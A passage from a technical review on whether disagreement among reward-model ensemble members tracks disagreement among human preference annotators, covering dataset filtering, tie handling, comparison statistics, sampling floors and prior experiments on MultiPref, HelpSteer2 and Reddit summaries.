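| Annotator identifiers, with many people labelling the same pairs | Difficult pairs from annotators' general habits |
| Repeat votes by the same people | Stable views from passing inconsistency |
| Reasons for each vote, and a later review of those reasons | Mistakes and different readings from different values, at least in part |

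Annotator identifiers help only if annotators label some of the same items. MultiPref is promising because, according to Zhang and colleagues, its annotators labelled about 225 pairs each, so a researcher could check whether someone regularly favours long answers. HelpSteer2 annotators averaged 75, and Wang and colleagues note that the same people rarely labelled the same set of samples. Repeat votes are even scarcer. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms because people rarely rate the same output twice in the more widely used preference datasets. The memory study has repeat votes, but each participant judged responses to their own queries, so it can't show how much different people disagree about the same pair.

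Repeat votes also don't reveal when annotators interpret a question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. If each votes consistently, their disagreement will look like a stable difference in values, although clearer instructions might remove it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators or testing statistically whether groups interpret an item differently.

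Chew and colleagues applied the framework to 500 natural language inference items and found that whether items or annotators varied more depended on the definition of error. Four annotators had labelled each item and explained their choices. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense. When an error was a label that differed from the consensus, the standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 0.74 for items and 0.30 for annotators. When an error was a label that its own annotator later rejected, the standard deviation was 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators.

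Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasoning more often than their general leniency would predict. Chew and colleagues see this as evidence of different interpretations, but acknowledge that a shared shortcut or shared training could produce the same pattern. With only four annotators, the estimates of how much people differ are uncertain.

### Ties, ratings and deleted votes

The measured split depends on whether annotators can declare a tie and how researchers count ties. Suppose two of four annotators choose A, one chooses B and one declares a tie. The vote share for A is 67% if researchers drop the tie and 62.5% if they count it as half a vote for each side. If the fourth annotator had to choose, it would be 50% or 75%. Ties make up 26% of the annotations in the version of MultiPref that *ResponseRank* used, so this affects many pairs. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang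 and colleagues removed the tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. That may reveal weak preferences, but it also forces indifferent annotators to pick a side.

Separate ratings can miss preferences that annotators report when asked directly. In 45.5% of HelpSteer2 pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still preferred one response overall.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how format affects the same people's judgments. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and used 720 pairs of responses, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two people judged each pair, once by rating each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between them, with "no preference" as an option. Agreement between annotators was similar in both formats, with a kappa of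 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices that included strength. But people's choices matched the preferences implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" on either side counted as a match.

The disputed items changed as well. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other, and the sets of highly disputed items overlapped by about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. However, nobody repeated the task in the same format, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency. Two votes per item also give a very noisy measure of how disputed it is.

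Filtering can change the split even more than the question does. HelpSteer2-Preference kept the three most similar votes on each pair, then discarded the 10% of pairs where those three were still far apart. Suppose three annotators find response 1 slightly better, while one finds response 2 better and another finds it much better. The filter deletes both votes for response 2, and a split of three to two becomes unanimous. For training, HelpSteer2-Preference also dropped pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, such as two slight preferences for one response and one for the other. These steps raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

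HelpSteer3-Preference went through similar filtering, so its kappa of 0.890 is a poor measure of how much its annotators originally disagreed. An ensemble that matched the filtered votes would be matching annotators only after researchers had removed much of their disagreement. The unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings also need careful interpretation, because contested pairs received extra annotators and therefore carry more weight in any count of individual votes.

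### Whose votes these are

A human vote share reflects the population the annotators came from, and none of these datasets used a random sample of the public. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators in the United States. MultiPref used fluent English speakers from the survey platform Prolific. Zhang and colleagues report 189 of them, while *ResponseRank* reports 227. HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, many of them selected for a relevant degree, programming experience or fluency in a language.

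Its annotators also came through two companies. Those from Scale AI tended to call one response better outright, while those from Translated, who handled the non-English prompts, more often gave weak preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, or that the non-English prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. Either way, when the two groups are pooled, the strength of a vote isn't a direct measure of how strongly people feel.

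Several projects selected annotators partly for agreement. The Reddit researchers wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment, so they trained labellers on shared examples, kept those who agreed with them often enough and dismissed the lowest performers. Among the 21 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, but even a broader mix of nationalities would not have let the votes freely reflect local opinion, because labellers were trained and selected to match the researchers' judgment. The company that supplied HelpSteer2's annotators removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with others, which excludes careless workers and probably also some careful ones with unusual views.

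The mix of annotators also affects the vote share on a single pair. If both of MultiPref's experts choose A and both crowdworkers choose B, A gets 50% of the vote. In a population where one person in ten has the relevant degree, the same preferences would give A only 10%.

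## Statistics for comparing the two disagreements

Comparing an ensemble with annotators requires one measure of disagreement from each for every pair of responses. For the ensemble, the variance of the members' scores for a single response is a poor measure, because each member's scores can include its own arbitrary constant, which can make the variance large even when the members agree completely. Suppose three members score response A at 1, 4 and 10 and response B at 0, 3 and 9. Every member prefers A by a margin of 1, yet the scores for A have a standard deviation of 4.6.

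Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these constants make the median and minimum of the members' scores meaningless. In the example, the minimum picks the member with the lowest constant. *RewardUQ* uses the centring penalty from Eisenstein's group and calls it a crucial, often overlooked step. Taking margins removes the constants exactly and needs no change to training, so it is the safer starting point. The variance of raw scores, which Banerjee and colleagues reported for their ten heads, isn't suitable for comparison with human votes.

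Margins also need a common scale. Suppose two members rank every pair identically, but one always gives margins twice as large, perhaps because it trained for longer. If their margins are 0.1 and 0.2 on one pair and 4 and 8 on another, they differ by 0.1 on the first pair and by 4 on the second. The spread is then largest on the easiest pairs, where both margins are large. Dividing each member's margins by their typical size over a fixed set of pairs removes this difference in scale. Converting margins to predicted probabilities also gives a common scale, but it makes the spread depend on how close the pair is.

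### Finding the contested pairs

Spearman's rank correlation tests whether the ensemble's spread is largest on the pairs that divide people most. Researchers rank the pairs by the spread of the members' margins, rank them again by the entropy of the human vote, and compute the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

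A perfect rank correlation can coexist with badly wrong proportions. Take four pairs and two invented ensembles:

| Human vote share for A | Spread of margins, first ensemble | Member vote share, first ensemble | Member vote share, second ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 100% | 50% |
| 65% | 0.3 | 100% | 35% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 100% | 20% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 100% | 5% |

The first ensemble's spread ranks the pairs in the same order as the entropy of the human vote, so the correlation is 1, even though its members always prefer the same response. The second ensemble also gets a correlation of 1 if we measure its disagreement by the entropy of its votes, but it favours the wrong response on three of the four pairs. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the same warning about correlations between variances, since shares of 0.2 and 0.8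 have equal variance but opposite meanings.

Some researchers use the standard deviation of human judgments instead of their entropy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) does this for language models that act as judges, and finds mostly weak rank correlations with human disagreement. The choice of measure matters for ratings but not for votes between two options, where both measures rank the pairs in the same order. For example, if two annotators rate a response 1 and 5, the entropy is the same as if they rate it 3 and 4, but the standard deviation is much larger.

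Zhang and colleagues treat the problem as detection instead. They label some pairs as contested and compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Ties count as half, and random guessing gives 0.5.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still produce many false alarms when contested pairs are rare. In MultiPref, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of pairs. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.8 and its scores are normally distributed with equal variance for contested and uncontested pairs, a threshold that catches half the contested pairs also flags about 12% of the others. At that rate of contested pairs, it would flag 55 contested and about 104 uncontested pairs out of 1,000.

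The result also depends on which pairs count as uncontested. If most annotators call a pair a tie, they agree, but a detector that flags small margins will treat the pair as contested. Adding more such ties to the test set lowers the detector's AUROC even if the reward model doesn't change.

### Comparing the proportions

Halpern and colleagues measure how closely the split among ensemble members matches the split among people, using the average squared difference between the member vote share and the human vote share. Rank correlation and AUROC don't measure this. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this error is zero for the true human shares. In the table above, the error is 0.10 for the first ensemble and 0.32 for the second.

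Squared error has a weakness of its own, which is that it rewards hedging. Consider an ensemble of two members that always rank responses in opposite orders. Its member vote share is 50% on every pair, so it contains no information about which pairs are contested. Halpern and colleagues compare their ensembles with a single reward model that always ranks the majority's choice higher, which counts as a vote share of 100%. If the majority's share is s, the two errors differ by

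(1 − s)² − (s − 0.5)² = 0.75 − s.

An uninformative ensemble that always predicts 50% therefore beats the best possible single vote whenever the majority's share averages less than 75%. In the data that Halpern and colleagues used, that average is 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2, 76% for PersonalLLM and 84% for Reddit summaries. On MultiPref, the constant 50% would win by 0.12, so beating the best single vote is weak evidence that an ensemble has learned how annotators split.

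When annotators can also declare a tie, a vote has three possible outcomes and the comparison needs a distance between whole distributions. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, use the Jensen-Shannon distance. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is

√(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)),

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over the outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

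This distance penalises errors near certainty more heavily than squared error does. Shares of 50% and 60% are 0.09 apart, while shares of 90% and 100% are 0.23 apart. This can be misleading when there are few annotators. If 90% of people prefer A, four annotators will all choose A about two thirds of the time, and a model that correctly predicts 90% will then be penalised by 0.23.

The name can also cause confusion because *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) uses the related Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the predictions of several models, without any human votes. This quantity equals the mutual information of an ensemble.

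Neither the squared error nor the Jensen-Shannon distance accounts for the order of graded answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition to predict annotator disagreement, uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered scales, which measures how far votes would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that, on MultiPref's five-point scale, half the annotators find A clearly better and half find B clearly better. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for a prediction that half find A slightly better and half find B slightly better, and 2 for a prediction that everyone declares a tie. The Jensen-Shannon distance is 1 for both predictions.

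Expected calibration error, a common check on predicted probabilities, isn't suitable here. It groups predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with how often the predictions are right. If "right" means matching the majority, a model that correctly predicts a 65% share for A on many pairs will be right every time, so it will appear 35 points underconfident. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, tested this on natural language inference items with 100 votes each. A forecaster that reported the human vote shares had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model.

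Checking calibration against individual votes instead of majorities removes that fault, but a model can still be calibrated on average and wrong on every pair. Suppose all annotators prefer response A on half the pairs, and 30% prefer it on the other half. A model that predicts 65% for every pair is perfectly calibrated on average, but each prediction is off by 35 percentage points.

### Counting unanimous pairs

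Singh and Pakrashi also use a simpler comparison, which sorts items by whether the annotators are unanimous and whether the models are:

| | Members unanimous | Members split |
|---|---|---|
| **People unanimous** | Both sides agree internally | Only the members split |
| **People split** | Only the people split | Both sides split |

The lower left cell matters most for using an ensemble as an admissible set, because it contains the pairs in which one response dominates the other although people disagree about which is better. But in this table a vote of 99 to 1 counts the same as one of 50 to 50, and the top left cell includes any pairs on which all the members prefer one response and all the people prefer the other.

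The table also depends on how many models and annotators vote. Singh and Pakrashi compared eight models with about 50 annotators per image in one of their datasets. If 95% of both populations would give the same answer, eight models would be unanimous 66% of the time, and 51 annotators only 7% of the time. Most items would fall in the lower left or lower right cell even if the models were a perfect sample of the human population. To avoid this, researchers can repeatedly draw equal numbers of ensemble members and annotators and average the resulting tables.

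Some agreement between the two groups is due to chance. If human annotators are unanimous on 30% of pairs and ensemble members on 60%, and their votes are unrelated, both groups would be unanimous or both would be split on 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46% of pairs.

### What four votes can show

Most preference datasets have far fewer than 50 votes per pair. If 75% of people prefer A, four randomly chosen annotators will vote as follows:

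| Votes for A and B | Probability |
|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 31.6% |
| 3 to 1 | 42.2% |
| 2 to 2 | 21.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 4.7% |
| 0 to 4 | 0.4% |

If 75% of annotators would prefer one response in a pair and four randomly chosen annotators label it, all four agree on about 32% of such pairs. The observed share who prefer that response has a sampling variance of 0.75 × 0.25 / 4 = 0.047, or a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

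This puts a floor under the squared error. Write p for the true human share, p̂ for the share observed among n annotators, and s for the member vote share. The error s − p̂ equals (s − p) + (p − p̂). Since p̂ equals p on average, the cross term vanishes when we square this and average over possible panels:

average of (s − p̂)² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

Even a perfect ensemble therefore has an expected error of 0.047 on these pairs. Halpern and colleagues prove the same result for a whole dataset. This floor makes every ensemble look worse than it is, but it doesn't affect which of two ensembles has the lower expected error.

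We can estimate the floor from the votes. If a of the n annotators choose A, the fraction of pairs of annotators who differ is

D̂ = 2a(n − a) / (n(n − 1)).

Any two annotators differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so D̂ equals that probability on average, whatever n is. A vote of 3 to 1 gives 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs of annotators differ, and a vote of 2 to 2 gives 0.67. The more obvious formula, 2p̂(1 − p̂), gives (n − 1)/n of the true value on average, so with four annotators it is a quarter too low. Dividing D̂ by 2n gives an unbiased estimate of the floor. Subtracting the average of these estimates from the measured squared error gives an unbiased estimate of the true squared error, provided the ensemble didn't train on the same votes.

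These formulas assume that annotators are independent draws from one population, and real datasets break this assumption. As *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes, each MultiPref pair has two votes from crowdworkers and two from experts. If every expert prefers A and crowdworkers are evenly divided, the experts add no sampling error, and the variance is 0.031 instead of 0.047. In such cases, researchers should estimate the variance separately within each group. HelpSteer2 added annotators when the first three disagreed strongly, so the number of votes depends on the votes themselves. Using only the first three votes would avoid this, if the data preserve the order of the votes.

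None of these statistics separates stable differences between people from inconsistency within each person, because that requires repeat votes from the same people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the rate at which two people differ, minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier choice, is twice the variance of people's individual probabilities of choosing A. In the earlier example, where these rates are 40% and 32%, the variance is 0.04. If each ensemble member is meant to represent a person, this is the natural figure to compare with the variance between members' predicted probabilities. For the five-member ensemble with margins from 0.2 to 1.0, that variance is only 0.004.

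### The ceiling on correlations

Few votes also limit how high a correlation can go. Let D be the true probability that two people differ on a pair, and let D̂ be its estimate from the votes. The sampling error in D̂ is unrelated to the ensemble's spread S, so it adds to the variance of D̂ without adding to its covariance with S. This gives

corr(S, D̂) = corr(S, D) × √(variance of D / variance of D̂).

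The ratio inside the root is the reliability of the labels. Since corr(S, D) is at most 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the root.

With four annotators per pair, the vote counts are enough to estimate this ceiling. If we divide the four annotators into two couples, the probability that both couples disagree internally is D². The couples can be formed in three ways. On a 2 to 2 vote, both couples disagree in two of the three, and on any other vote, at least one couple agrees. The average of D² is therefore two thirds of the fraction of pairs that split 2 to 2. Subtracting the square of the average D̂ gives the variance of D.

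For example, suppose the true shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. On average, 40% of pairs will be unanimous, 40% will split 3 to 1 and 20% will split 2 to 2. The average D̂ is 0.333, the variance of D is 0.133 − 0.111 = 0.022, and the variance of D̂ is 0.078. The reliability is 0.29 and the ceiling is 0.53. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.32, which many readers would call weak.

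Disagreement among a few annotators can be a poor estimate of disagreement in a larger group. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) drew small panels from 100 annotators who had each judged natural language inference items. The entropy of a panel's votes correlated with the entropy of all 100 at 0.44 for three annotators, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty. These items had three possible labels, and their creators had selected them for low agreement, so the figures don't carry over directly to preference data.

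The formula is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations, which are also affected by many tied votes. Simulating votes can give the ceiling for rank correlations. AUROC has a similar problem, because some contested pairs look unanimous and end up in the wrong group.

The ensemble's spread is also noisy. With five members, the standard deviation of the margins is typically off by about a third of its value. This error matters for conclusions about a training method, since another five members would give a different spread, but not if the question is only about these five members, for instance because a developer plans to use them as an admissible set.

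### Close pairs

Ensemble members and annotators may split on the same pairs because the two responses are nearly equal, as in the earlier calculation where members differed only through random error. This produces a real correlation between the two disagreements, but the members' average margin alone might predict human disagreement just as well as the margin and their spread together.

Some measures of ensemble disagreement depend on the mean margin. For example, the variance of the members' predicted probabilities shrinks as the mean margin grows, even if the margins are equally spread on every pair. This variance will therefore correlate with human disagreement wherever the mean margin does.

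The remedy is to compare pairs with mean margins of similar size. Here are 800 invented pairs:

| Size of mean margin | Spread of margins | Pairs | Share that annotators contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | High | 300 | 60% |
| Small | Low | 100 | 60% |
| Large | High | 100 | 20% |
| Large | Low | 300 | 20% |

Across all 800 pairs, annotators disagree on 50% of those with high spread and 30% of those with low spread, so spread predicts annotator disagreement with an AUROC of 0.60. The AUROC is 0.50 both among pairs with small mean margins and among pairs with large ones, so spread doesn't improve the prediction once the mean margin is known.

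With real data, researchers can predict human disagreement from the size of the ensemble's mean margin, then test whether adding the margin's spread across members improves predictions on held-out pairs. The fit should allow a curved relation between mean margin and disagreement. Otherwise, the spread may improve predictions only because it compensates for a badly fitted straight line.

Zhang and colleagues use a score that suits this test. Their reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and they rank pairs of responses by |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), where low values indicate disagreement and λ is chosen on separate development data. Setting λ to zero leaves only the margin, so the gain in AUROC from a non-zero λ measures how much the spread contributes. An ensemble could use the same score, with the absolute value of its mean margin in place of |μ_A − μ_B|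 and the spread of its members' margins in place of σ_A + σ_B.

The mean margin is only a rough measure of how close people find two responses, so even after controlling for it, spread may improve the prediction just by making up for errors in the mean. Controlling for the mean can also hide a real match. If half the ensemble members have a margin of 5 and half have a margin of −5, the mean is zero because the members disagree, so controlling for it removes part of the effect that researchers want to detect.

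An even human vote can come from indifference or from strong, opposite preferences, so vote shares alone can't show what a large ensemble spread means on the closest pairs. Ten reward models would represent indifference with ten margins near zero, and opposition with five large positive margins and five large negative ones. To test whether the spread distinguishes these cases, researchers need repeat votes or ratings of preference strength, such as MultiPref's "clearly better" and "slightly better".

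### Statistics and baselines to report

No single statistic is enough, and improving one can leave another unchanged. Kohli found this with label smoothing, which moves every training label the same distance toward equal probabilities. It brought a model's predictions closer to the human distributions, but its entropy still correlated with human entropy at only 0.45 to 0.49, much as before. A useful comparison of an ensemble with annotators would report at least the following:

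| What to test | Statistic | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whether members and people split on the same pairs | Rank correlation between the spread of margins and D̂, alongside its ceiling; AUROC for strong, opposite preferences | Uncertainty of a single model's prediction; shuffled spreads |
| Whether they split in the same proportions | Squared error between vote shares, minus the sampling floor | 50% for every pair; a single model's predicted probability; half the annotators |
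| Whether spread adds information beyond closeness | Improvement on held-out pairs when spread joins the mean margin | Spreads shuffled among pairs with similar mean margins |
| Whether one response dominates while people disagree | Two-by-two table with equal numbers of voters | Table expected if the two sides were unrelated |

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) also reports results separately for unanimous and divided items, because good performance on easy items can hide poor performance on the rest. With four votes per pair, though, the "unanimous" group will contain many pairs on which the wider population would disagree.

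The most important baseline is a single reward model. Its predicted probability p can be used to forecast the human vote share, and p(1 − p) to forecast how much people disagree. If an ensemble does no better than one of its members used this way, there is little reason to think that its disagreement reflects disagreement between people. The ensemble's mean predicted probability is a stricter baseline, because it benefits from averaging but ignores how the members differ.

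Shuffling the spreads among pairs shows what correlations chance alone would produce. With 500 test pairs, the number Zhang and colleagues held out from each dataset, shuffled rank correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.045, so a correlation of 0.05 would be very weak evidence of a relationship. Shuffling only among pairs with similar mean margins preserves the effect of closeness, so any correlation beyond the shuffled ones must come from something else.

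One half of the annotators can serve as a human baseline for predicting the other half's preferences. In MultiPref, each half should contain one expert and one crowdworker so that differences between the two groups don't count as prediction errors. Even then, two annotators predict poorly. If 75% of people prefer A, the squared error between two pairs of annotators averages 0.19, while predicting the true share would give an average squared error of 0.09 against either pair. An ensemble could therefore miss the true share by 30 percentage points and still match the human baseline.

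Larger panels make it much more demanding. Nie and colleagues had a new group of 100 annotators label 200 items from each of their three datasets, and the Jensen-Shannon distance from the original 100 annotators averaged between 0.04 and 0.07. A prediction that gave every label equal probability had a distance of between 0.30 and 0.38. Baan and colleagues used 20 votes to predict the distribution of 100 votes that included those 20, which makes the expected squared error about a third smaller than it would be with two separate groups. In a further check, Kohli avoided this overlap by training on the votes of 80 annotators and testing on the votes of the other 20.

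## Tests on reward models trained in the usual way

No published study appears to have tested directly whether an ordinary reward-model ensemble disagrees on the same pairs as people do. Such a test would involve training several reward models in the usual way, measuring how much their margins vary on each pair, and comparing that with the votes of several people on the same pairs. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the variance among their ten heads reflects real differences in learned preferences, but they measured it on benchmark responses and did not compare it with vote splits. Halpern and colleagues had vote counts, but they trained their ensemble to reproduce those counts and compared it with an ideal single model, not with an ordinary ensemble.

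Suitable data is scarce. *Whose Gold?* points out that PRISM, for example, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. A direct test still looks feasible with the Reddit summaries, which include the pairs with 22 votes that Gooding and Mansoor describe. Halpern's group drew 3,217 pairs from that dataset, with an average of 7.6 annotators each. The evidence so far is all indirect because it comes either from ensembles without repeated human votes or from single reward models with them.

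### Spread and error on Reddit summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test on the Reddit summaries, but did not use the repeated votes. They started every ensemble member from the same pretrained language model, gave each a new final layer with random starting values, and fine-tuned the whole network. Each member trained on its own resample of the data, in which a comparison counted either twice or not at all. They then used the variance between the members' predicted probabilities to choose 4,096 comparisons for training, hoping to find those most worth labelling. The resulting reward models were not significantly more accurate than ones trained on a random choice.

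To find out why, they needed to know the true probability of each choice, which one human label per pair can't show. They trained an oracle reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then drew labels at random from these probabilities, trained new ensembles on part of the data, and measured each ensemble's error on a pair as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's. The rank correlation between variance and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. Resampling the data made no statistically significant difference.

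This correlation is with error, which does not measure human disagreement. If the oracle gives a pair 50% and every member predicts 50%, the simulated annotators are as divided as possible, but variance and error are both zero. If the oracle gives 99% and the members' predictions range from 60% to 95%, variance and error are both substantial, although nearly all the annotators would agree. A direct test would correlate the variance with the oracle's p(1 − p) instead.

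Even the correlation of 0.36 may partly reflect how close the pairs are to 50%. For small errors in the margin, the KL divergence is proportional to p(1 − p), and the variance of the predicted probabilities is proportional to the square of p(1 − p). If the margins were equally spread and equally far from the truth on every pair, a pair at 50% would have about 2.8 times the KL divergence and 7.7 times the variance of a pair at 90%. The two measures would then rise and fall together even though the spread of the margins couldn't be used to predict where the errors are.

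Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and they suggest pretraining several. Eisenstein's group later found that models with different pretraining often choose different responses, which supports this explanation. Changing the pretraining might make members more varied, but it would not by itself make them vary as people do.

The ensemble's average prediction did much better. When it gave one summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people chose that summary roughly 70% of the time. This fits the earlier argument that an ordinary ensemble's mean predicted probability should reflect the proportion of people who prefer each option, although calibration on average doesn't show that each prediction was right.

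### Spread and closeness in ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same human choices between chatbot replies, shuffled differently for each model. For every pair of replies, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten models' margins in favour of the reply the annotator had chosen. They then sorted the pairs by mean margin into 20 groups. The standard deviation was lowest in the middle groups and rose toward both ends, where the models strongly favoured or strongly opposed the annotator's choice.

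If people split mainly on close pairs, this is the opposite of what a match would require. But the result depends on how one measures ensemble disagreement, as three of the paper's examples show. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that the margins are normally distributed:

| User's request | Mean margin | Standard deviation of margins | Members expected to back the annotator's choice | Standard deviation of predicted probabilities |
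|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 | About 5 in 10 | 5 points |
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | None | 0.3 points |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | All | 0.02 points |

The ten models disagree least about the request for a running routine when disagreement is measured by the spread of their margins, but most when it is measured by their votes or predicted probabilities. Both replies only ask the user what kind of running or programme they want, so people might well split on it too.

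Differences in scale between the models could explain much of the U shape. The standard deviation is about 13% of the mean margin in the study example and 11% in the address example, as we would expect if the models broadly agreed but some gave larger margins than others. The researchers suggest instead that the models disagree more about strong preferences and wrong labels. Rescaling each model's margins to the same typical size would help decide between these explanations.

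The researchers checked the dataset's labels against GPT-4 rather than further human votes. They sorted the validation pairs by mean margin and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest margins, 54.4% in a group near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. The mean margin is therefore a good predictor of whether GPT-4 will agree with a label. In this check, they didn't test whether the spread of the margins improves this prediction.

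About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean margin, and the researchers treat these labels as possibly incorrect. When they reversed the labels with the lowest margins and trained new models on them, accuracy improved. But negative margins would also appear if people had different preferences and nobody made a mistake. If 65% of people prefer more detailed replies, a model that learns this pattern will give a negative margin to the 35% of labels that favour shorter ones, and reversing those labels would erase the minority's preference.

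### Member disagreement and ambiguous labels

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses an ensemble to decide which comparisons need an expensive label, and it measures disagreement between ensemble members separately from ambiguity in the labels. The ensemble has 20 output heads on a shared network. For each prompt, each head scores 20 candidate responses and votes for the one it scores highest. If the votes are widely spread, an outside judge labels a pair of responses to that prompt. Otherwise the ensemble's average prediction supplies the label.

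AERO measures a pair's ambiguity as the average entropy of the heads' predictions, which is the aleatoric term from the standard decomposition. The maximum is 0.693 in natural-logarithm units, and AERO discards pairs above 0.6 as intrinsically ambiguous. If all the heads make the same prediction, this removes every pair with a predicted probability between 29% and 71%. A pair on which 65% of people prefer one response has an entropy of about 0.65, so AERO would discard it if every head predicted the human vote perfectly.

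Singhal and colleagues check neither measure against human votes. Their judge is a reward model that always gives the same answer for the same pair, so its labels contain no random variation for the ambiguity measure to detect. Yet the filter removed many examples when first applied, before settling at 5 to 10 per round by about round 30. The researchers think removals fell because the heads grew more certain as labels accumulated and because the candidate responses became easier to tell apart. To the extent that the extra labels were responsible, the filter had been removing pairs that the heads had not yet learned to judge, which is epistemic uncertainty even though the formula classifies it as aleatoric.

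Disagreement between ensemble members was still useful for choosing what to label. Across three runs, sending high-disagreement prompts to the judge worked better than sending the same proportion at random. This contrasts with Gleave and Irving's result. They suspected that human labels on their data sometimes varied too much for epistemic uncertainty to stand out. Using a judge whose labels never vary removes that problem, which may explain the contrast, but the experiments also differ in many other ways.

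Agreement between the heads was a less reliable sign. In an audit of 6,381 pairs that the ensemble had labelled, its labels matched the judge's only 76.4% of the time. These pairs came from prompts on which the heads disagreed relatively little, and they had the most confident average predictions.

### Single reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues used data with repeated human votes, but they tested single reward models rather than ensembles. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the merged labels or every annotator's label, and tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They also tested two larger public reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, on MultiPref.

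The aim was to detect pairs on which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. For models that give each response a single score, the researchers treated a small margin as a sign of disagreement. They also trained models that predict a distribution of scores or ratings, shown in the last three rows:

| Reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.494 | Not tested |
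| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | Not tested |
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression on ratings, merged labels | Not tested | 0.488 |
| Regression on ratings, all labels | Not tested | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, trained on which response won | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on graded preferences | 0.615 | 0.582 |
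| Distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | Not tested | 0.648 |

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the test sets contain contested pairs at the same rate as the full datasets, there are about 55 in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. Most of the single-score results are therefore indistinguishable from guessing. Nemotron's result is so low that chance is unlikely to explain it, and the results of 0.615 and 0.648 are clearly better than chance.

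Ties that annotators agree on could help explain the scores below 0.5, because a detector that treats small margins as disagreement will flag these ties too. In the regression model trained on merged labels, the average difference between the two responses' rewards was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie.

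Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.55 for telling contested pairs from agreed preferences and 0.35 for telling them from agreed ties. If a third of the uncontested pairs are ties, its overall AUROC is 0.48. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether they included ties, but their MultiPref results are consistent with ties lowering the AUROC. Nemotron, which has the lowest AUROC, gave ties less than half the average margin it gave agreed preferences. Skywork, which has the highest AUROC of the single-score models, separated the two much less. Its average predicted probability for its preferred response was 76% on ties and 84% on agreed preferences.

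Even so, leaving out the ties would probably not make the regression model a good detector, because an average difference of 1.34 is not far below 1.57. Contested pairs often contain very different responses, such as a long answer and a short one, and a reward model that has learned what the majority prefers will score one of them much higher. Language-model judges show the same pattern. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref picked a winner in 73.1% of agreed preferences and 76.0% of strongly contested pairs, but in only 42.6% of agreed ties.

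These experiments test whether a reward model can identify the contested pairs. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) instead compared a reward model's predictions with estimates of how people's preferences would split. They asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs from six datasets, then averaged the guesses. The reward model was a widely used one based on DeBERTa-V3, a smaller language model.

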